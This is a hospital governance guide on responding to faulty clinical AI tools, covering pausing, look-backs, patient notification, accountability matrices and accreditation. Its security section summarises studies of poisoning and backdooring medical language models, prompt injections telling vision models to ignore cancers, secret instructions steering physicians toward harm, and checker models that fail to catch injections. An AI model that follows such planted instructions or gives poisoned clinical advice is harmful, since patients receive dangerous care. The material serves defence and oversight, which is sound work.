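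The right choice depends on what would replace the tool. If nurses can screen every patient by hand and would find 35 of the 50, the hospital should switch the model off, as long as the screening doesn't take them away from other urgent work. If they would find only 20, it is probably safer to keep the weakened model running, tell staff that a missing alert is less reassuring than it used to be, and add checks for the patients at highest risk. The companion guide has a similar test, which is to suspend the tool if the risk of harm outweighs the benefit of keeping it on.

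Stopping even the discharge tool causes delays. Doctors have to write 60 more summaries on Thursday, which takes them about 15 hours in total. Three patients stay an extra night because their paperwork isn't ready, and three people in the emergency department wait longer for a bed. The hospital should record these effects along with the errors, so that it learns about the harm from stopping the tool as well as the harm from stopping it too late.

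### Working without the tool

A manual fallback is a written procedure for doing the work without AI. The Council says every tool in an important clinical workflow must have one, and that hospitals must train staff to use it and test it at least once a year. It also recommends working out what would happen if the tool were unavailable for one hour, 24 hours, 72 hours or a week.

An hour without the discharge tool can need a very different plan from a full day without it. Doctors can probably absorb the hour. A full day requires 30 extra hours of their time, or nearly four more doctors working eight-hour shifts. A hospital that used the time saved by AI to book more patients may not have those doctors.

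*Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* notes that an outage can force fertility clinics back to manual protocols for decisions such as when to transfer an embryo. A clinic that waits until an outage to look for its manual protocol may miss the right time to act.

Staff may also have lost the skill the fallback requires. After the Polish endoscopists began using AI, their odds of finding a growth without it were about 31% lower, after adjustment for other differences. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct study of this effect, so nobody knows how common it is. A hospital can test its staff by having them work a shift without the tool and comparing the results. Talking through an imaginary outage in a managers' meeting wouldn't reveal the problem.

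In the invented case, doctors return to the hospital's old template, which copies the medicine list directly from the discharge orders. Some newer doctors have never used it, and the on-call pharmacist spends much of the evening helping them. Staff also find that the portal assistant uses discharge summaries to draft replies to patients. The hospital pauses the assistant for recently discharged patients until their summaries have been corrected. The Council recommends mapping such links between tools beforehand, because a fault in one can spread to the next.

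### Looking back for other patients

A look-back is a search for every patient whose care the faulty output may have affected. It needs a start time, an end time and a way to identify the patients at risk. Here the tool drafted 300 summaries between the update and the stop: 120 on Tuesday, 120 on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday.

The team has to start from the discharge orders and compare them with those summaries, because searching the summaries for the names of anticoagulants would miss every list that had left them out. By 4:30 p.m., the software has identified 48 patients whose orders included an anticoagulant. Two pharmacists check these patients' records, spending about five minutes on each, and finish at 6:30.

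| Group | Patients |
|---|---|
| Summaries drafted between the update and the stop | 300 |
| Anticoagulant in the discharge orders | 48 |
| Anticoagulant paused and restarted during the stay | 20 |
| Anticoagulant missing from the AI's draft | 15 |
| Anticoagulant missing from the signed summary | 9 |
| Already at home | 8 |

Doctors had added the missing drug back to 6 of the 15 faulty drafts, apparently without telling anyone. If even one of them had reported the omission on Tuesday, the hospital might have stopped the tool two days earlier.

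The team also has to test its assumption that the fault began with the update. The pharmacists check 48 similar patients who went home just before the update and find no omissions. If the fault had been equally common then, the chance of finding none would be less than one in 10,000. On Friday the team compares all 300 summaries with the orders for every kind of medicine and finds 11 more patients whose lists lack a restarted drug, mostly for diabetes or blood pressure.

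Drift is harder to investigate because it has no clear starting point. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* describes a tool at Penn Medicine that predicted which patients were likely to die, so that doctors could discuss their care with them. The tool became 7 percentage points worse during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ravi Parikh, the oncologist who led the study of the decline, said the tool failed hundreds of times to prompt such a conversation. A retrospective review would have to find the patients for whom the tool gave no prompt, and for many of them the conversation would come too late to help.

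### Telling the patients

Patients who may be in danger should hear from the hospital before the look-back is complete. In the invented case, a doctor starts phoning patients as soon as the pharmacists find the first omission. The doctor reads each patient's record before the call, because restarting the drug might harm someone who has since had a bleed. Patients also need clear instructions about missed doses so that they don't take several at once.

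By 8:15 p.m. the doctor has reached seven of the eight patients. The eighth doesn't answer, so a home-care nurse visits at 8:30 on Friday morning. Five of the eight had kept taking the drug because they had tablets at home or followed the label on the box. The other three had stopped, and one of them has a swollen leg. She returns to the hospital, where a scan finds a blood clot.

The Council's guides say little about what to tell patients. The main guide mentions notifying patients as one possible urgent step, and the companion guide says to follow the law and hospital policy. The hospital should tell the woman with the clot that her summary left out a drug she needed, that an AI tool drafted it and a doctor signed it, and what treatment she needs now. It should also apologise and tell her that it is investigating. Nobody can be certain that the missed doses caused the clot, since clots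 sometimes form in people who take every dose. The doctor should explain this without using it to play down the mistake.

The hospital contacts all 19 patients who went home with a faulty medicine list, including the 11 with other missing drugs, and sends corrected summaries to them and their family doctors. It doesn't need to contact patients whose lists were right. Telling only the patients who were harmed, to avoid alarming the rest, would be a mistake because the others still have a wrong list and may show it to another doctor.

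### Repairing, retesting and restarting

The Council sets conditions for putting a tool back into use. The hospital or vendor must find and fix the root cause, then retest the model against its original standard and on data that represent the period of the incident. Clinicians must review whether any care given during that period needs follow-up. The hospital should reassess the tool's risk level and record what it learned.

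At 11 a.m. on Friday, the vendor reports that the update changed how the tool reads paused orders. It offers to restore the earlier version while it works on a correction, and warns its other customers. The hospital has found no errors outside the medicine lists in its checks, so at noon it switches the rest of the tool back on. Doctors keep copying the medicines from the orders.

Over the weekend, the model owner tests the earlier version on the inputs for all 300 summaries from the incident, plus 100 older cases in which doctors had restarted an anticoagulant. Together, these include 120 cases of the kind that triggered the fault. The model owner runs each one three times, and the tool never omits the anticoagulant. The true error rate for such cases could still be as high as about 2.5%. The hospital has about eight of them a day, so the tool might leave out an anticoagulant as often as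 once every five days.

That isn't good enough for such a dangerous error, so the hospital adds a simple check that doesn't use AI. It compares each medicine list with the discharge orders and stops the doctor from signing if an anticoagulant is missing. The engineers test the check with the 15 faulty drafts, and it blocks all of them. A similar check could have prevented the incident.

On Monday at 10 a.m., the CMO approves the medicine list for two wards. A pharmacist checks every list there for a week. The trial is too small to reveal a rare fault, but it shows whether the new check disrupts the doctors' work. The doctors complain that it also blocks summaries when a doctor has deliberately stopped the drug at the last minute, so the engineers add a way to record that decision. The following Monday, the hospital restores the medicine list on all its wards.

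The hospital then reviews the whole incident. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a proposal for reviewing such cases, recommends that review leaders be independent of the AI's developers and have no relationship with the vendor. The reviewers find that the tool ran with the fault for 65 hours, but the hospital stopped it within 50 minutes of the pharmacist's discovery. Even an instant stop would probably not have reduced the number of patients affected. Testing the update on Monday night, before doctors used it, could have protected all of them. The hospital therefore adds the restarted-anticoagulant cases to its standard test set and asks the vendor to hold future updates until the updated tool passes the test.

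## When a wrong output may be a security incident

In the anticoagulant case, a mistake in the vendor's update caused the error. But when the pharmacist found the first faulty summary, she could see only that a drug was missing from the medicine list, which could have had several other causes. The hospital's prescribing system might have stopped sending restarted drugs to the tool. Someone might have broken into the vendor's systems and altered the update. Or a referral letter in the patient's record might have contained a hidden instruction for the model to leave the drug out.

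The right response depends on the cause. Restoring an earlier version can fix a bad update, but an intruder who still has a working password can change the tool again or move to another system. A hospital that treats an attack as an ordinary fault may also overwrite the evidence. The CISO should therefore hear about a serious AI error as soon as the CMO does, even though most such errors probably have an innocent cause.

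Clinicians are unlikely to recognise tampering. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 225 physicians used an AI model to make decisions about real, anonymised cases from their own field, neurocritical care. Each physician used the same model under two sets of secret instructions, one telling it to steer them towards correct options and the other towards harmful ones. They made harmful decisions 2% of the time under the first set and 49% under the second. Only two physicians said they suspected manipulation. A hospital should therefore expect the first sign of an attack to be an ordinary safety report about a wrong output.

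### Poisoned training data

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tested data poisoning during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general model to a particular task. They fine-tuned several models on real patients' notes paired with harmful answers. GPT-4o then recommended dangerous drug combinations for 60% of patients, up from 1%, and vaccines for 20%, down from 88%.

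The poisoned models did about as well on standard medical questions as models fine-tuned on clean data. On one exam-style test, the model that recommended dangerous drug combinations scored 80.2%, and its clean counterpart scored 80.8%. A hospital that relied on general test scores would have had no reason to suspect the poisoned model.

The attack needed a lot of poisoned data, and its effect weakened as Yang and colleagues mixed in more clean examples. However, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* cites studies in which 100 to 500 poisoned samples were enough to plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the dataset. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a particular trigger. Planting one probably takes fewer examples than changing a model's advice to most patients.

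The same paper describes a hypothetical insider who adds about 250 poisoned images to a set of a million. The resulting radiology tool misses early lung cancers more often in some demographic groups. Because the errors look like familiar health disparities, the hospitals take years to discover the cause.

### Hidden instructions

A language model receives its instructions and the patient's documents together as input, so it may follow a sentence in a document as if it were an instruction. Exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection. The Health Sector Coordinating Council considers it particularly dangerous in healthcare because hospitals routinely give these tools faxes, outside records and patients' messages, whose contents the hospitals don't control.

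Images can carry hidden instructions too. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, gave four general-purpose models images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. In 594 simulated attacks, they added instructions to ignore the cancer, some of them in text that a person could easily overlook. The models missed many more cancers:

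| Model | Cancers missed normally | Cancers missed with added instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The researchers didn't need access to the models' internal workings. They tried having a second copy of the model look for malicious content, but this did not protect Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. A hospital that uses one model to check another shouldn't assume that the checker will resist an attack that worked on the first.

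Newer models have done better but are still vulnerable. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 surgical video clips. The accuracy of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 80% to 50% when misleading text appeared throughout a clip, and to just over 70% when it appeared only briefly. The model's output occasionally included a warning that the text didn't match the video.

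Neither study tested a product in use at a hospital. Many image-reading devices produce only a score or a mark on the scan and don't take written instructions, so this kind of attack wouldn't work on them. The risk is greater for tools that read free text from outside the hospital, such as record summarisers.

### Tampered updates

An attacker could also alter a tool after it leaves the vendor's developers and before it reaches the hospital. One altered component could reach every customer and affect several tools if they share an underlying model. If two apparently unrelated tools go wrong on the same day, the security team should check what the tools have in common.

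The attacker may not need to change the model. When Yang and colleagues gave malicious instructions to an unmodified GPT-4o, it recommended dangerous drug combinations for 61% of patients, almost the same share as after poisoned training. Investigators therefore have to check the tool's standing instructions and settings as well as its model files.

### Whether such attacks have happened

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone using these methods to make a hospital's clinical AI give wrong output. In *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026) note that threat models for clinical AI are based mainly on laboratory demonstrations. From their analysis of records from 2017 to 2024, they argue that known attackers could reach AI systems with techniques already used against hospitals, but they do not show that any attacker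 has done so.

The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring, because a hospital that doesn't save outputs or track versions could easily record an attack as an ordinary error. But criminals who want money have more direct ways to get it than corrupting a discharge summary, such as stealing records or locking a hospital's computers. Tampering is probably rare, but the first checks are quick enough to be worth doing after any serious unexplained error.

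### Telling tampering from drift

Drift usually develops gradually and affects many patients. Four signs should make investigators consider tampering, although each can have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Errors start suddenly | A vendor update or a change in a data feed | Compare the start time with the log of approved changes |
| Errors have a narrow trigger, such as one drug or one sender | A software bug | Find what the affected inputs have in common |
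| Files, settings or versions change without explanation | An update that the vendor didn't announce | Compare them with the vendor's originals |
| Access logs show an unfamiliar account or unusual hours | Overnight maintenance | Ask the account's owner to confirm the activity |

The anticoagulant fault had two of these signs. It began suddenly and affected only patients whose drug had been paused and restarted. A fault that develops slowly could also be an attack, because poisoned data can gradually reduce a tool's accuracy for particular groups of patients.

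Some signs are much stronger evidence of tampering than others. As an invented example, suppose that one in 200 serious AI errors comes from tampering, and that errors start suddenly in 80% of tampering cases and 30% of ordinary faults. A sudden start then raises the probability of tampering from 0.5% to only 1.3%. Suppose investigators also find a file change that neither the hospital nor the vendor can explain. If such changes occur in half of tampering cases and one in 200 ordinary faults, and are unrelated to how suddenly the errors start, the probability rises to about 57%. This difference shows why investigators should check the files early.

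To check whether a file has changed since the vendor released it, the security team compares its hash with that of the vendor's original. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. If the hashes don't match, someone has changed the file or it has become corrupted. A match rules out changes after release, but not poisoned training data, a break-in at the vendor or hidden instructions in a document the AI system reads. A digital signature shows that the file came from someone with the vendor's signing key.

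Investigators next run the saved inputs several times through an older copy of the tool that the hospital trusts. If the older copy gives the right output, the fault is probably in the new version, and the vendor has to identify the change responsible and show who approved it. If the output is still wrong, investigators check the inputs against their original sources. They then remove any suspicious text or correct any corrupted values and run the tool again. If the error disappears, the bad data probably caused it, and investigators can trace how that data got into the record.

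In the anticoagulant case, the hospital can treat the incident as a clinical software fault if the vendor's records show that its own engineers made the faulty change for an ordinary reason, and if the installed files match the files the vendor released.

Clean access logs are weak evidence that no break-in occurred. Rahi and colleagues found that 12 of the 44 attack groups, malware families and campaigns they studied used valid accounts, whose log entries look like normal activity. Five longer campaigns lasted an average of at least 517 days. A hospital that keeps its logs for 90 days might have no record of the original break-in.

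### Restoring care without losing evidence

Clinicians want a safe tool back quickly because a long outage can harm patients. The security team wants to isolate the affected systems and examine them before anyone changes anything, because a hasty repair can destroy evidence or leave an intruder with access.

A hospital can best reduce this conflict by keeping good records before an incident. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends keeping every version of the model the hospital has used, along with its settings and instruction templates. If the hospital also saves inputs, outputs and access logs, the team has much less to copy in an emergency. The team should record the hash of each copy and who handled it, so it can later show that nobody altered the evidence.

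Suppose a sepsis tool stops producing alerts at 2 a.m. and its files don't match the vendor's originals. The same server sends laboratory results to the wards. The security team wants to disconnect the server for six hours to copy everything on it, but doctors would then have neither laboratory results nor alerts.

A reasonable compromise is to block the server's connections to the outside world but leave the laboratory feed running, with staff confirming critical results by phone. The security team first copies the model, settings and logs, which takes 40 minutes. Engineers then start a trusted older version on a separate machine and test it on known cases, while investigators keep the original server's files untouched. Nurses screen patients by hand in the meantime, and the wards get their alerts back by 4 a.m.

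The most recent backup isn't always safe to restore, because the tampering may have begun before the hospital made it. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Artificial Intelligence 2026 Guidance Previews* (2025) lists secure, verifiable model backups as an aim of the Council's planned work on AI incidents. Any backup also needs the usual retest before it is used.

The security team may also want to keep the investigation quiet so that the intruder doesn't erase evidence. Clinicians still need an immediate warning to stop relying on the tool, but the warning can leave out the reason.

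### Joint command

The Council's response template puts a security leader in command and names the CMO or patient safety officer as clinical safety lead. The Council's model charter for an AI governance committee gives patient safety priority when recommendations conflict. That principle is sound, but it doesn't always favour restarting an AI tool quickly, because a tampered sepsis tool that falsely reassures nurses could be more dangerous than no tool.

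During an incident, the CMO can decide whether clinicians may use the output and what they should do instead. The CISO can decide which systems to isolate and what evidence to save first. Either should be able to stop the tool, but both should agree before it restarts. If isolating a system would interrupt care and they can't agree, the executive on call should decide within a fixed time, perhaps 15 minutes.

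Having two leaders could slow the response. The hospital can reduce this risk by having one person run the calls and keep the timeline, while the CMO and CISO each make decisions in their own field.

The Council also recommends that more than one person approve high-impact uses of the controls that pause or disable an AI system. This makes it harder for an intruder with one stolen password to switch off a tool that patients depend on. But finding a second person at 3 a.m. could take too long, so it seems better to let one authorised person pause the tool and to require two to restart it or make a permanent change.

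The Council recommends that clinical and security staff rehearse each type of AI incident together at least once every two years. At least one exercise should start with an ambiguous clinical error, such as a wrong medicine list, because one that starts with a ransom demand doesn't test whether anyone would think to call the CISO.

### When privacy breach rules apply

Privacy breach rules depend on what happened to patients' data, so they can apply even when an AI tool's output is correct. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, generally requires hospitals to notify patients after their unsecured health information is improperly used or disclosed, unless a risk assessment shows a low probability that the information was compromised. *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data* (Diaz, 2026) describes a case in which a worker put patient data into an unapproved AI tool.

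An ordinary AI error can also be a privacy breach. If a tool copies one patient's test results into another patient's summary and the hospital sends out that summary, the hospital has disclosed private information without any attack. After an intrusion, the chief information security officer has to check whether the attacker could have read patient records, even if the only known damage is a wrong output.

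The EU and UK versions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) define a breach more broadly, to include security failures that lead to the loss or unauthorised alteration of personal data. An attacker who changes a patient's record could therefore cause a reportable breach without copying any data. A hallucination that didn't result from a security failure generally wouldn't count as a breach.

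The anticoagulant omissions would not have triggered HIPAA's notification rules because they exposed no data, even though one patient developed a clot. An error like this can go unaddressed if the privacy officer closes the case because no data leaked, the security team closes it because there was no intruder, and clinical leaders assume that IT is dealing with it. The Council's template for cybersecurity reports to the board counts AI-related patient safety events only if they have a "cyber nexus", so a board that relied on those reports alone might never hear about the omissions.

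The hospital can prevent this by keeping one shared record of each incident. The security team can rule out an attack and the privacy officer can rule out a breach, but the case should stay open until the patient safety officer confirms that staff have fixed the clinical fault and followed up the affected patients.

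## Who answers for an AI tool inside the hospital

In the anticoagulant case, the deputy CMO switched the discharge tool off, the model owner retested it, and the CMO decided when doctors could use it again. They could act quickly because the hospital had settled beforehand who would make each decision. Without that groundwork, a hospital can have a committee, a patient safety officer and two named owners for every tool, and each of them may still expect someone else to act.

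### Doing a task and answering for it

Hospitals often set out duties in a RACI matrix, a table that shows who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. In the Health Sector Coordinating Council's version, the responsible person does the work, the accountable person ultimately answers for it, those consulted give their views, and those informed receive updates.

"Responsible" and "accountable" mean nearly the same thing in ordinary English, so "doing a task" and "answering for it" are clearer terms. In the anticoagulant case, two pharmacists did the look-back and the CMO answered for it. If the pharmacists had missed half the affected patients, the CMO would have had to explain why and put it right.

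A committee can consult a nurse about a new sepsis tool, hear that the ward can't cope with more alerts, and approve the tool anyway. The Council therefore says that decisions affecting care must include clinical representatives with "appropriate authority (not merely advisory input)".

Managers usually try to have exactly one person answer for each task, because two people can each leave it to the other. The Council's matrix names more than one accountable role for 19 of its 44 tasks, and only two of those entries explain how the roles divide the task. For example, the chief information officer (CIO), who runs the hospital's computer systems, and the CISO both answer for reviewing and testing vendor updates. Better testing at that step could have prevented the anticoagulant incident, and neither executive represents clinicians. A hospital that adopts the matrix should first reduce each shared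 entry to one role or write down who covers which part.

### Who holds each decision

The table shows a workable division of six decisions about a tool. Asterisks mark inferences. The other entries follow the Council's matrix and templates, except for the clinician's authority over one patient's care, which follows *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable* (Justice, 2025). In that American Medical Association article, the association's CMIO says that clinical decisions must stay with clinicians. In the table, "clinical owner" means the Council's "business owner", and "model owner" means its data scientists.

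| | Approve the tool | Set its limits | Use an output for one patient | Pause it | Restart it | Accept the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside clinician | Consulted* | Informed* | Does and answers | Informed* | Informed* | Informed* |
| Clinical owner | Does | Does* | – | Consulted | Consulted* | Does* |
| Model owner | Does* | Does* | – | Does* | Does (retesting) | Does* |
| CMO | Consulted | Consulted* | – | Answers (clinical safety) | Answers* | Consulted* |
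| CMIO | Consulted | Consulted* | – | Consulted* | Consulted* | Consulted* |
| CISO | Consulted | Consulted* | – | Answers (security) | Must agree* | Consulted* |
| AI governance committee | Answers | Answers* | – | Informed | Informed* | Answers |
| Board | Informed (highest-risk tools) | Sets hospital-wide limits | – | Informed* | Informed | Informed |

The committee can answer for approving a tool only if it has the power to reject it. The Council's model charter lets a hospital choose whether its committee decides or only advises. If the committee only advises, the hospital must name the executive who makes the decision and answers for it.

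How closely anyone examines a proposal depends on its risk score. The Council's template scores each tool from 0 to 3 on each of five criteria, which are patient safety, influence on clinical decisions, autonomy, data sensitivity and possible bias. A total of 5 to 8 is medium risk, and 9 to 12 is high. Suppose the security team gives the discharge tool 2, 1, 1, 2 and 1, for a total of 7. A pharmacist who knows that patients follow the medicine list at home might raise the first two scores to 3 and 2, making the total 9. In a medium-sized hospital, those two points determine whether the proposal goes to a more senior body. Yet under the Council's matrix, the CISO answers for the risk level of every tool, and clinical leaders are only consulted. It would be better for the CMO to answer for the clinical scores.

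Setting a tool's limits means deciding which patients and tasks it is for and when it should alert staff. The model owner can calculate how many extra alerts a lower threshold would produce, but the clinical owner has to judge whether nurses have time for them. An engineer who changes the threshold without consulting the clinical owner is also changing how many sick patients the tool misses.

Clinicians are responsible for their patients' care, but not for the tool's error rate. If a committee approves an AI scribe knowing that doctors catch only half of its serious errors, it has accepted that the other half will get through. The hospital can't then reasonably treat each missed error as a personal lapse by the doctor who signed the note.

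The committee is too slow to control pauses, since the model charter has it meet monthly, with extra meetings for urgent matters. The CMO and CISO need standing authority to pause a tool, and each needs a deputy who can use it at night. For restarts, the Council makes the AI program lead and general counsel accountable for retesting the model and notifying regulators, but it doesn't say who decides that clinicians can rely on the tool again. The CMO is the best fit for that decision because it is mainly a clinical judgement.

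Some risk remains even after a good repair. When the model owner retested the discharge tool, the results couldn't rule out a rate of one omission every five days. An engineer can report that figure but shouldn't decide whether it is acceptable. The Council recommends recording each accepted risk with the extra safeguards and a deadline for fixing the problem. The record should also name the person who accepted the risk.

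The board has final responsibility. Joint Commission International, which accredits hospitals outside the United States, defines a hospital's governing body as the people with ultimate authority and responsibility for setting policy and maintaining quality of care. Boards can't examine every tool, so the Council asks them to write a statement of how much AI risk the hospital will take. The statement covers how much autonomy a tool can have without the board's knowledge, when AI can directly influence treatment, and how many AI-related safety events are acceptable.

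A board limit on reported events could backfire. If the limit is five per quarter, managers have a reason to discourage the sixth report. A limit on the error rate in audited notes would be safer, because staff can't lower that rate by not reporting errors.

### How hospitals organise the work

The Council suggests a different structure for each size of hospital:

| Hospital | Suggested structure |
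|---|---|
| Small (under 200 beds) | An existing quality or compliance committee takes on AI, and one leader coordinates the work, perhaps part-time |
| Medium (200 to 500 beds) | A permanent AI subcommittee with clinical, security, privacy and legal members refers high-risk decisions upwards |
| Large (over 500 beds) | A dedicated committee with its own charter reports to the board or a board committee |

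A small hospital might form a separate committee only when it passes a threshold it sets itself, such as the Council's example of five active AI systems or one high-risk system. US hospitals with any AI reported about nine uses on average in 2025, and many small hospitals may therefore already have passed the five-system mark.

In a small hospital, one person may hold several of the roles in the table. If the CMIO chose the tool, runs it and chairs the committee, nobody independent checks it. The hospital could ask a clinician from a neighbouring hospital to review its highest-risk tools.

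Large systems don't always set up a separate structure for AI either. *Making AI Guidance a Part of Digital Health Governance* (Cheney, 2025) describes how Yale New Haven Health added an AI advisory committee to its existing oversight of digital tools. About 15% of its digital applications openly used AI at the time, and its chief digital health officer, Lee Schwamm, said the share could reach 60% within a year. At that share, a separate AI review system would have covered mostly the same software as the existing one.

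Schwamm chairs the committee, whose members include the CIO and the chief quality officer. Cheney does not list the CMO or the CISO as members, though they may have a say elsewhere. A hospital that copies this model should make sure the people who can pause a tool know what the committee approved and why.

At Duke Health, each AI tool's clinical and model owners put fixes in place, while separate reviewers reach their own conclusions about what went wrong.

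In England, the NHS standard DCB0160 requires organisations that introduce health IT systems to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management. The officer oversees a hazard log, which lists the ways the system could harm patients and the safeguards against each. The officer also oversees a safety case, which sets out the evidence that the system is safe enough to use. A companion standard, DCB0129, requires manufacturers to have a clinical safety officer too.

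For an AI scribe, the hazard log might list an allergy missing from the note, the checks that should catch the omission, and evidence of how often those checks work. This is more useful to the committee than a general promise of human review. But the NHS designed these standards for conventional software, and an AI tool can become less accurate when the patients change. The hospital therefore has to keep updating the safety case with its monitoring results, and a clinical safety officer who covers dozens of systems may not have time to do this.

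### The Joint Commission's guidance and certification

The Joint Commission has a lot of influence over US hospitals because it accredits so many of them. Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with CHAI in June of that year, with the aim of spreading AI guidance to more than 80% of US healthcare organisations. The first result was Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which appeared on 17 September 2025. According to the National Law Review, it was the first formal framework of its kind from a US accrediting body. It is voluntary and has seven elements:

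| Element | Main advice to hospitals |
|---|---|
| Policies and governance | Set up formal oversight, name a leader with technical expertise and update the board regularly |
| Privacy and transparency | Tell patients, when appropriate, that AI directly affects their care, and get consent where relevant |
| Data security | Encrypt patient data, control access and limit what vendors may do with the data they receive |
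| Quality monitoring | Ask vendors how they tested a tool, then keep checking it locally |
| Safety reporting | Share AI-related events confidentially with an independent organisation |
| Risk and bias | Find out whether the developer tested the tool on patients like the hospital's own |
| Education and training | Train staff for their role and for each tool they use |

Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to use existing quality, safety and compliance structures where possible and don't require a separate AI team, which makes their guidance practical for small hospitals. But they don't specify who should be able to switch off a faulty tool or who decides when executives disagree. They also call for a leader with technical expertise, ideally in AI, whereas the English standard calls for a clinician. A technical leader may be better at spotting drift, and a clinician at judging how much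 it matters to patients, so a hospital with only one of them still lacks some of the expertise it needs.

CHAI (2026) then released more detailed playbooks on 27 May, after workshops and working groups involving more than 150 health AI leaders. They cover eight areas: policy, organisational structures, resources, managing a tool from selection to retirement, risk assessment, data, outside vendors, and training and feedback. Each playbook sets out basic controls, with examples and templates.

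CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a presentation for health centres in New York, summarises the advice on structures, which is that an organisation should appoint a governance lead, form a committee from several departments, create a standard process for proposing tools, and define how staff can escalate a problem or override a tool. This comes closer than the 2025 guidance to specifying who decides what, although each organisation still has to choose the people for these roles.

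One of CHAI's risk tools relies too much on human review. It rates a tool as low risk on that factor if a relevant expert always reviews the output before anyone acts on it. In the portal-message experiment, doctors reviewed every draft and still missed about two-thirds of the errors. The rating should depend on how many errors the reviewers catch. (CHAI's tool does consider other factors, including the consequences of failure and the time available to step in.)

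The Joint Commission launched its Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification a few days after the playbooks came out. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring, and transparency and training. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that any healthcare organisation can apply, even without Joint Commission accreditation, and that the playbooks provide the framework for certification.

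The Joint Commission's certification assesses the organisation and does not approve its AI products. Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) describes what reviewers may look for, such as written rules on permitted and prohibited uses, a plan for dealing with bias, and support for explaining AI to patients. A certified hospital could therefore use an AI scribe that makes serious errors in 5% of drafts. Its monitoring should find the problem, but the certificate doesn't show how many errors reach patients.

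Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a health system in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certification. Its announcement describes formal governance, continuing monitoring and training for each role, but gives no error rates. The programme is too new to show whether certified hospitals are safer. The certification would be more informative if the Joint Commission asked applicants for evidence that their oversight works, such as the share of planted errors their clinicians catch and how long they took to stop the last faulty tool.

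Voluntary standards may become mandatory in practice. The National Law Review expects the guidance to influence future accreditation, and the Health Sector Coordinating Council tells hospitals to prepare for AI-specific accreditation requirements. *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026) reports that the American College of Radiology's program will start with ten pilot sites in 2027 and assess how radiology facilities govern, introduce and monitor AI.

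### One chief AI officer or shared responsibility

Some organisations put one executive, a chief AI officer, in overall charge of AI. Staff then know whom to call, and the officer can see every tool in use. The officer might notice that a scribe and a summariser depend on the same model, or that the committee has left a decision open for three months. The officer could also decide who answers for each of the 19 tasks that have several accountable roles in the Council's matrix.

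But one person is unlikely to be the best judge of drug doses, network security and statistics. Other executives may also start to treat AI errors as someone else's problem. And a chief AI officer whose job is to introduce ten new tools this year has a reason to play down a fault in one of them. Duke's separate oversight is meant to avoid this conflict of interest.

Neither the Council nor CHAI insists on a new post. The Council says small and medium-sized hospitals can give the work to an existing executive, and CHAI accepts either a governance lead or a chief AI officer.

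Most hospitals with predictive AI share at least part of the responsibility for it among several people. In the 2024 federal survey that Chang and colleagues analysed, 66% had a committee or task force accountable for evaluating their models. This figure doesn't show that committees work better than a single leader, and it covers evaluation, not the power to pause a tool. A committee can also exist without clear rules. CHAI says that under 30% of health systems have a formal AI governance framework, but it gives no source.

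The best arrangement is probably one coordinator and several decision-makers. The coordinator keeps the inventory, prepares the committee's meetings and follows up on overdue decisions. The CMO keeps authority over clinical use, and the CISO over security. In a hospital system with dozens of tools, coordination could easily be a full-time job for a chief AI officer. In a small hospital with six tools, the CMIO could do it, as long as someone else reviews the tools the CMIO chose.

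### When the CMO wants a tool on and the CISO wants it off

Suppose a hospital has a tool that predicts which ward patients are about to deteriorate. At 4 p.m. on a Friday, the vendor reports a security flaw that could let an attacker change the tool's scores through the vendor's remote maintenance connection. A fix will take ten days, and the security team has found no sign that anyone has used the flaw.

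The CISO wants the tool off until then. The CMO wants to keep it on because an earlier trial suggested that, without it, nurses would be late to recognise about four deteriorating patients a week, or about six in ten days.

Under the Council's rules for such conflicts, patient safety comes first, and an unmitigated security risk that could endanger patients rules a tool out, whatever its clinical benefit. Taken literally, the second rule would require switching the tool off even if that harmed more patients than the security flaw was likely to. The Council partly corrects for this by also recommending that hospitals weigh benefits against risks.

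As a rough calculation, suppose that switching the tool off would delay treatment for six patients, and that if someone secretly lowered the scores, 30 patients would get late treatment before staff noticed. Leaving the tool on is then the better choice if the chance of such an attack in the next ten days is below 20% (6 ÷ 30). The CISO can't calculate the exact chance, but can probably say whether it is above or below 20%.

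The CISO can also reduce the risk by closing the vendor's remote connection, which the tool doesn't need for its daily work. The CISO estimates that this would lower the chance of an attack to well below 1%. The flaw would then no longer be an unmitigated risk, so under the Council's rules the hospital could accept the remaining risk, with safeguards and a deadline.

The division of authority in the table has a weakness if the CISO still disagrees. Either executive can pause a tool, but both must agree to restart it, so the CISO alone could switch it off and keep it off. That bias towards keeping tools off suits a discharge tool better than one that nurses rely on to notice sick patients.

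The Council lets the CMO and CISO take an unresolved disagreement to executive leadership, but doesn't say which executive decides or how soon. The hospital should settle both in advance. When there is no sign of an attack, the chief executive or a named deputy could have one hour to decide. The deputy shouldn't be the person in charge of expanding the hospital's use of AI.

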